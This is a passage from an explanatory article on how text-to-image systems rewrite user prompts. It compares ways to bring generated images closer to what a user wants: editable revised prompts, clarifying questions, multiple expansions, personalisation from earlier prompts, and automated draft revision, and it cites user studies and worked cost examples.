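Turning the rewriter off can make the picture worse if the generator learned only from long captions, as one of Zeng and colleagues' models did. A user who turns it off and types "a wedding cake" may get a worse picture only because the prompt is short. The drop in quality therefore doesn't show that the rewritten prompt matched what the user wanted.

A verbatim prompt doesn't have to be short, though. The baker could take the rewriter's paragraph, replace the white icing with dark chocolate, delete the flowers and send the result with the rewriter off. She would keep the benefit of a long prompt and choose its contents herself. This makes editing more useful to her than only being able to turn the rewriter off.

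Checking a rewritten prompt also takes effort. Users can easily miss two words about a bow tie in a 129-word description of a raccoon, particularly if they like the rest. An app could help by highlighting everything the user didn't write, or by listing the additions one per line with a button to remove each. It should also mark replacements. If the user asked for "formal clothes" and the rewriter wrote "tuxedo", the rewriter has narrowed the request even though it hasn't added a new object.

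### What the revised prompt can't show

Even a full and accurate revised prompt doesn't show the generator's defaults. If a bow tie appears in every picture but the prompt doesn't mention one, users can't trace it to any word in the prompt.

Newer image models add a planning stage before they render the picture. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, from December 2026, describes a setting named complexity that controls how much the model plans. It has three levels, and the default is the highest. The model doesn't support reasoning.summary, the setting that returns a summary of the reasoning in OpenAI's language models, so developers can't use it to get a summary of the planning.

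The guide's example asks for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a full stadium. OpenAI made one image at each level:

- At low complexity, the trophy has a crown on it, and a large banner hangs in front of the team.
- At medium, a laurel wreath decorates the trophy and the shirts have crests. The banner is still in front.
- At high, the sign is in the stands, which leaves more room for the players.

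The prompt doesn't mention a crown, a wreath, crests or a sign, yet a sign reading "CHAMPIONS" appears at every level. Lower complexity didn't lead to fewer additions here. With only one image per level, some of the differences may be due to chance.

An outsider can't tell from the pictures whether the word came from a rewriter, from the planning or from habits learned in training. The boundaries between these may not be sharp. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI called an earlier model in the series a "generalist model" and declined to specify its architecture. If one network both interprets the request and produces the picture, some decisions may never exist as text that anyone could display.

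A product therefore shouldn't present revised_prompt as a full explanation of the picture, as the label "Why your picture looks like this" would. "Text sent to the image model" would be an honest label, if it's accurate.

### Whether showing the rewrite helps

The best experiment on prompt rewriting, by Jahani and colleagues, didn't test whether people do better when they can read and edit the rewrite, though it seems obvious that they would. The researchers hid the rewriting from participants, so the results don't show how much of the loss on the copying task people would have avoided by reading the revised prompts.

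Showing users the rewritten prompt could help or hurt. In the copying task, a participant who could read the revised prompt might notice the invented supermarket and ask for a plain background. Reading several rewrites might also teach people which details are worth specifying. But a fluent paragraph may look complete, and users might approve it without comparing it with what they had in mind.

A developer could test this with the same kinds of copying and open-ended tasks, randomly assigning people to one of four versions: hidden rewriting, rewriting shown after the image, rewriting they can edit before the image, and no rewriting. To find out whether people read the text, the developer could add a detail that contradicts the target to some rewrites in the copying task and count how many participants remove it. If most leave it in, an edit box gives them less control than it appears to.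 The developer should also report how long each version takes, because someone who wants any cake for the corner of a slide may not want to spend two minutes editing to get a better one.

### What to do about something unrequested

Suppose a theatre asks for a poster of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The actor's costume has a grey cravat, but the raccoon in the picture is wearing a bow tie. The theatre could go through these steps:

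1. **If everything else is right, edit the picture.** OpenAI advises identifying what should change and what must stay the same, and making one change at a time. Here the request would be to replace only the bow tie with a grey cravat and leave the rest alone. With OpenAI's models, the user can also circle the tie on a separate transparent layer. For a small edit it's worth starting with low complexity, because higher settings can introduce unwanted changes. Check the whole picture afterwards, and if one part has to stay identical to the last pixel, paste the edited area into the original.

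2. **Otherwise, look for the detail in the revised prompt.** Use the text that belongs to this particular image. If the product doesn't show one, ask for it, but treat the answer as a lead and not as a record.

3. **If the bow tie is in the text, replace it.** Deleting the words would leave the neckwear open again, and the generator might well draw a bow tie by default. Write "a grey silk cravat" in their place. Then send the edited text with the rewriter off or by the most direct route available. If the only route goes through a rewriter, ask it to use the text unchanged and compare what comes back.

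4. **If the bow tie isn't in the text, add the cravat to the prompt.** Turning the rewriter off is unlikely to help, because the detail probably came from the generator. Describe what should be there before trying "no bow tie", since generators often draw things that a prompt rules out. (OpenAI does recommend stating exclusions such as extra text and logos, so its newer models may handle them better.) Google's Media Studio has a separate box for things that shouldn't appear.

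5. **Make several images before deciding that the change worked.** If the old prompt produced a bow tie in 30% of pictures, five pictures in a row without one would happen about 17% of the time anyway (0.7⁵). For a single poster, one good picture is enough. A developer who wants to fix the problem for every user needs a larger sample, with the revised prompt saved next to each image.

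## Asking the user, learning preferences or offering alternatives

Users who can read and edit a revised prompt can correct the system's guess about what they want. The system can also avoid relying on one blind guess by asking the user, drawing several versions, consulting the user's earlier prompts, or looking at a draft and revising it.

Suppose someone types "a birthday card for my boss". The user knows that the boss keeps bees and hates jokes about her age but didn't type this, and hasn't yet thought about whether the card should be a watercolour or a photograph. A rewriter that makes a single guess could easily turn the request into a prompt for a cartoon about getting old.

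### How a system picks a question

Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so a system has to choose its questions. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from Google DeepMind that does this using a "belief graph". A language model reads the prompt and lists the things that might appear in the picture, including some that the user didn't mention. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might give a fork a 35% chance of appearing. It also lists possible values for each detail, with probabilities, and rates the importance of each thing and detail.

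The uncertainty about a detail is its entropy, which is highest when many values are equally likely and zero when one is certain:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The simplest version of the prototype then asks about the detail with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = I_{\text{object}} \times I_{\text{detail}} \times P_{\text{object}} \times H$$

I stands for importance and P for the probability that the object appears at all. With invented numbers, the birthday card might look like this:

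| Open detail | Importance of object | Importance of detail | Chance that object appears | Entropy in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of the card (formal 40%, warm 35%, joking 25%) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Colour of the border (eight equally likely) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.00 | 0.48 |
| Shape of the cake (three equally likely) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.32 |

The system is less certain about the border than about the tone, but it asks about the tone because a wrong tone would matter more. Once the user answers, a language model merges the answer into the prompt, and the system builds a new graph from the longer text. The model is instructed not to add anything that neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The prompt grows, as in ordinary prompt expansion, but the new content comes from the user.

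The probabilities and importance ratings are still a language model's guesses, and Hahn and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone finds the same things important. The method also works best for details with a short list of likely values. Ruth's name matters a lot on her card, but a multiple-choice question is unlikely to include it, so the user needs a box to type it in.

### Does asking help?

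Hahn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing questions. The first used the score above. The second gave a language model the belief graph and the conversation and had it write the question. The third gave the language model only the conversation and some principles, such as avoiding repetition and making questions easy to answer. A simulated user, with a detailed description of a target image, answered 15 questions. The table shows how well the final images matched that description, according to a vision-capable model.

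| Image collection | No questions | Score | Language model with graph | Language model with principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photos) | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| ImageInWords (detailed scenes) | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| DesignBench (artistic scenes) | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |

Asking helped in every case, but the method that explicitly calculated uncertainty did worst of the three. It sometimes asked about things the prompt had already settled, such as whether a cake was present. The freer methods asked more open-ended questions, whose answers provide more information but take more effort to give.

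The size of the gain is partly explained by the difference in information: the generator in the "no questions" column had only a short prompt, while the others also had 15 answers drawn from a full description. The test also didn't include a rewriter that makes a single guess for comparison.

Human raters ranked four images by closeness to the target. Three came from methods that ask questions, and one was made without questions. The paper reports that an image made with questions came first in more than 80% of cases, but random choices would have given 75%. For content on ImageInWords, the figure was 78.5%, barely above chance. The evidence is much stronger for style on DesignBench, where the image made without questions came first only 3% of the time.

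In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, about 60% said clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help them, and another 31.5% said the questions could help. They were rating a proposed feature, so the survey measured their expectations.

### Questions with pictures as answers

Hahn and colleagues' experiments used older models and simulated users. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on people with their own ideas for a picture. Its system also chooses questions by importance and entropy, but it shows a picture for each answer. The pictures share the same starting noise and settings, and only the wording for the detail in question changes, so the user can compare a watercolour version with a photographic one without having to describe either.

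In the study, 128 people each did a task such as designing a logo, a poster or a dream interior. Half answered picture questions, and the other half wrote and revised prompts by hand. The group that answered questions rated the match between the images and their ideas 19.8% higher and needed an average of 4.88 rounds of image generation, compared with 8.06 for the other group. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

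The count of rounds doesn't include the example pictures. Participants answered 676 questions, or about 10.6 each. If every question showed four pictures, each participant would see about 42 extra pictures, far more than three fewer rounds would save. The company has to pay for these pictures, even though the user only glances at them. Participants found just over half of the questions useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back.

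In the group that was asked questions, a language model also turned the answers into a full prompt suited to the generator. The other group had no such help, so the study can't separate the benefit of the questions from that of the automatic prompt writing. Wen and colleagues compared questions with automatic rewriting alone, using simulated users on a set of professional design tasks. Similarity to the target image was 0.471 with the original prompt, 0.513 after automatic rewriting, 0.596 when a language model chose the questions freely, and 0.613 when the system chose them by importance and entropy. Most of the gain came from having answers, however the questions were chosen. The difference between the two ways of choosing questions is small compared with the margins of error, so a developer could reasonably begin with a language model and a few good principles.

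Questions can also help people who don't yet know what they want. One participant said a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". But Wen and colleagues point out that their method assumes the user already has preferences to uncover, and suggest that purely exploratory tasks may need a different approach.

### Several expansions of one prompt

When a user is exploring, a system can write several expansions of the prompt and draw one picture from each. *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (Datta, Ku and colleagues, 2023) describes this as sampling "uncommitted aspects of the image in text space". For Ruth's card, one expansion might specify a watercolour of flowers, another a formal design in gold lettering, and another a cartoon. Seeing the pictures side by side shows the user that the style was open, which a single picture can obscure.

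The generator alone also gives different pictures for the same prompt, but Datta and colleagues argue that these may be less varied and less attractive than pictures from expanded prompts. According to Hahn and colleagues, Datta's human study showed an increase in user satisfaction. This is a reason to offer several expansions, although a user who wants a card to send can like a varied set and still not find a suitable one.

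Expansions can also vary in unhelpful ways, such as giving four cards different borders when all four show a white cake. *POET* (2025), a later system, looks for ways in which a generator's images resemble one another and expands the prompt to vary those features. Its user study, in which every participant tried four versions of the system, separately examines whether people see more variety and whether they reach results they like better or with fewer prompts. Developers should also test these separately, since unwanted variety only gives users more pictures to look through.

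A choice among finished pictures is also hard to interpret. If the user picks the watercolour of flowers, they may like watercolours, like flowers or not want a joke. Wen and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by changing one detail at a time, but settling several details then takes more rounds.

### Using a person's earlier prompts

A system that remembers its users may be able to guess more accurately what they want without asking. For *Tailored Visions*, the best-known early example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected about 300,000 prompts from 3,115 users of their own image website. When a user enters a new prompt, the system finds the three most similar prompts in that person's history. It then instructs ChatGPT to rewrite the new prompt to suit the person's taste, while keeping the main objects and staying within 70 words.

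To test this, the researchers set aside two prompts per user and had ChatGPT shorten them. They then compared the images generated from the shortened and rewritten prompts with the user's original images. Similarity was 0.627 with the shortened prompts and 0.680 after personalised rewriting. When ChatGPT rewrote the prompts without the user's history, its general guesses lowered similarity to 0.591.

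The test probably overstates how well the method works somewhat. The researchers picked the two prompts at random instead of taking the latest ones, so a user's "history" could include prompts written afterwards, which a real system wouldn't have. Some of these may even be variations on the same picture.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test on their website, in which 247 people made 905 images without knowing whether the system had personalised their prompts. They report 17.1% more "save" actions with personalised prompts. But they compared these prompts only with the originals, so people may have preferred the images because the prompts were longer, whether or not the additions matched their taste.

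#### When past taste overrides a new wish

One of the paper's measures compares each image with a five-phrase summary of the user's past preferences, so an image can score well by resembling the user's usual pictures even if the user wanted something else this time. When the researchers gave ChatGPT seven past prompts instead of three, the match with general taste rose from 0.618 to 0.627, but similarity to the picture the user had made fell from 0.680 to 0.665. The differences are small, but we would expect them if past taste were starting to displace the current request.

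In one example from the paper, a user whose earlier prompts often involved snowy landscapes asked for "Sky Waterfall", and the rewriter put a snow-covered mountain behind it. The user may have welcomed the snow, but nothing in the new request implied it.

Ruth's card is a harder case because the picture is for someone else. If the user once made a birthday card for a nephew, with cartoon dinosaurs and bright colours, the system would probably retrieve it because the two requests are similar. But the user's taste in children's cards is a poor guide to what Ruth would like. A developer can reduce the risk by showing which past prompts influenced the picture and letting the user exclude them. It would also help to use the history only for style, and only when the new prompt doesn't suggest a different purpose.

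More recent systems also learn from the choices people make as they go along. In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues train a system to improve a set of images for a user through successive prompt expansions. They combined sequences of choices collected from human raters with larger existing datasets to model different types of preference and how people choose. For Ruth's card, a choice among the pictures now on the screen is better evidence of what the user wants than the dinosaurs are.

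### Revising after seeing a draft

The methods so far try to find out what the user wants. A system can also draw a picture first and correct it, as people often do themselves. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Navigator*, automate this with three models. The navigator writes prompts and decides what to do next, the generator draws, and the reviewer criticises each picture and gives it a score. After each picture the navigator has three options:

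- stop
- refine, which edits the current picture
- regenerate, which starts again from a new prompt

The system makes at most three pictures and delivers the one with the highest score, even if a later one turned out worse.

The choice between editing and starting again depends on the picture. In a preliminary test that tried both at each step, starting again gave the better result 47% of the time and editing 39%, with the rest tied. To teach the navigator when to do which, the researchers trained it with a reward for the whole sequence. Leaving out a small bonus for correctly formatted output, it is

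$$\text{reward} = P + 0.25R - 0.025E$$

P is the best score in the sequence, R is the score of the last picture, and E is the share of the extra turns used. Suppose three pictures score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The reward is 0.9 + 0.175 − 0.025 = 1.05. If the navigator stopped after the second picture, the reward would be 0.9 + 0.225 − 0.0125 ≈ 1.11. The navigator therefore learns to stop when a picture is good enough.

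With this method, the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B reached 79.1% accuracy on T2I-ReasonBench, compared with 57.7% on its own. Part of that gain may come from the navigator's first rewrite, which happens before any image is generated. In a speed test with a different reviewer, the loop took 52.5 seconds per result, or 21.7 seconds with a slightly less accurate version of the navigator that skips written reasoning.

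Revising can also worsen images for simple requests. On GenEval's short prompts, the loop did worse than a single attempt until the researchers added the reward-based training.

#### Who judges the picture

In Generation Navigator, a model reviews the picture and the user sees only the result. Accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 80.4% when the researchers replaced the reviewer with four other models, so the navigator doesn't depend on one particular reviewer. But the benchmark tests whether images meet the prompt's requirements, including those that take reasoning to work out. A reviewer can detect that a card reads "Happy Brithday" and have it corrected. It can't infer from "a birthday card for my boss" that the boss hates jokes about her age, so it may give full marks to a well-drawn card with such a joke and end the revisions.

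The user could take the reviewer's place, since people already stop, edit and start again. They would reject the joke at once, and the navigator could turn their complaint into a better prompt. But the user would have to look at every draft, including those with faults that a model could have caught. It makes more sense to let a model check spelling, counts and other stated requirements first, and leave the user to judge the rest.

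### What each method costs for one card

Suppose the card could have one of three tones and one of four styles, and the user also has to supply Ruth's name and her interest in bees. The counts below are for one run of each method, working as described.

| Method | Questions to the user | Pictures | Likely result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in words | 3 (tone, style, what to include) | 1 | Has her name and the bees, but the user has to choose a style without seeing it |
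| Asking with pictures | 3, one of them typed | 8 (3 tones, 4 styles and the final card) | The same, with a style the user has seen |
| Several expansions | None | 4 for a sample, 12 for every combination | Probably includes a suitable tone and style, but not her name or the bees |
| Earlier prompts | None | 1 | Depends on the history, and may have dinosaurs |
| Revising, model as judge | None | Up to 3 | Correctly spelled, but may still joke about her age |
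| Revising, user as judge | None, but an opinion on each draft | Up to 3 | No age jokes, and her name if the user thinks to mention it |

Each new choice adds pictures only for its own options if the system asks about it separately, but multiplies the number needed to show every combination. If the user also had to choose between two layouts, picture questions would need two more examples, for ten pictures in all, while drawing every combination would take 24. Alternatives are therefore best for one or two broad choices that are easier to see than to describe, such as style. Questions are better for several separate details, and for facts the system cannot guess.

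A question is worth asking only if it saves more trouble than it causes. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess is right, L the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and c the cost of answering. The system should ask if

$$(1-p)L > c$$

In the example, the best guess about tone is right 40% of the time. If a wrong guess wastes a minute of the user's time and a question takes ten seconds to answer, asking saves 36 seconds on average, before subtracting those ten. For someone who wants any cake to fill the corner of a slide, L is close to zero, so the system should draw one without asking. The rule applies when the user has an answer, and if they don't, showing them pictures is a better way to help them find one.

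Earlier prompts take little effort to use and help most when people repeatedly make the same kind of picture, such as illustrations for a series. Automatic revision is worth the wait when the request includes details a model can check, such as lettering or a specific number of objects.

For the card, a sensible combination would be one typed question ("Is there anything the card should mention or avoid?") followed by four pictures in different styles, plus any corrections. A model would check the spelling before the user sees the pictures. None of these studies tested this combination, so a developer would have to compare it with a single good guess on real users' requests.
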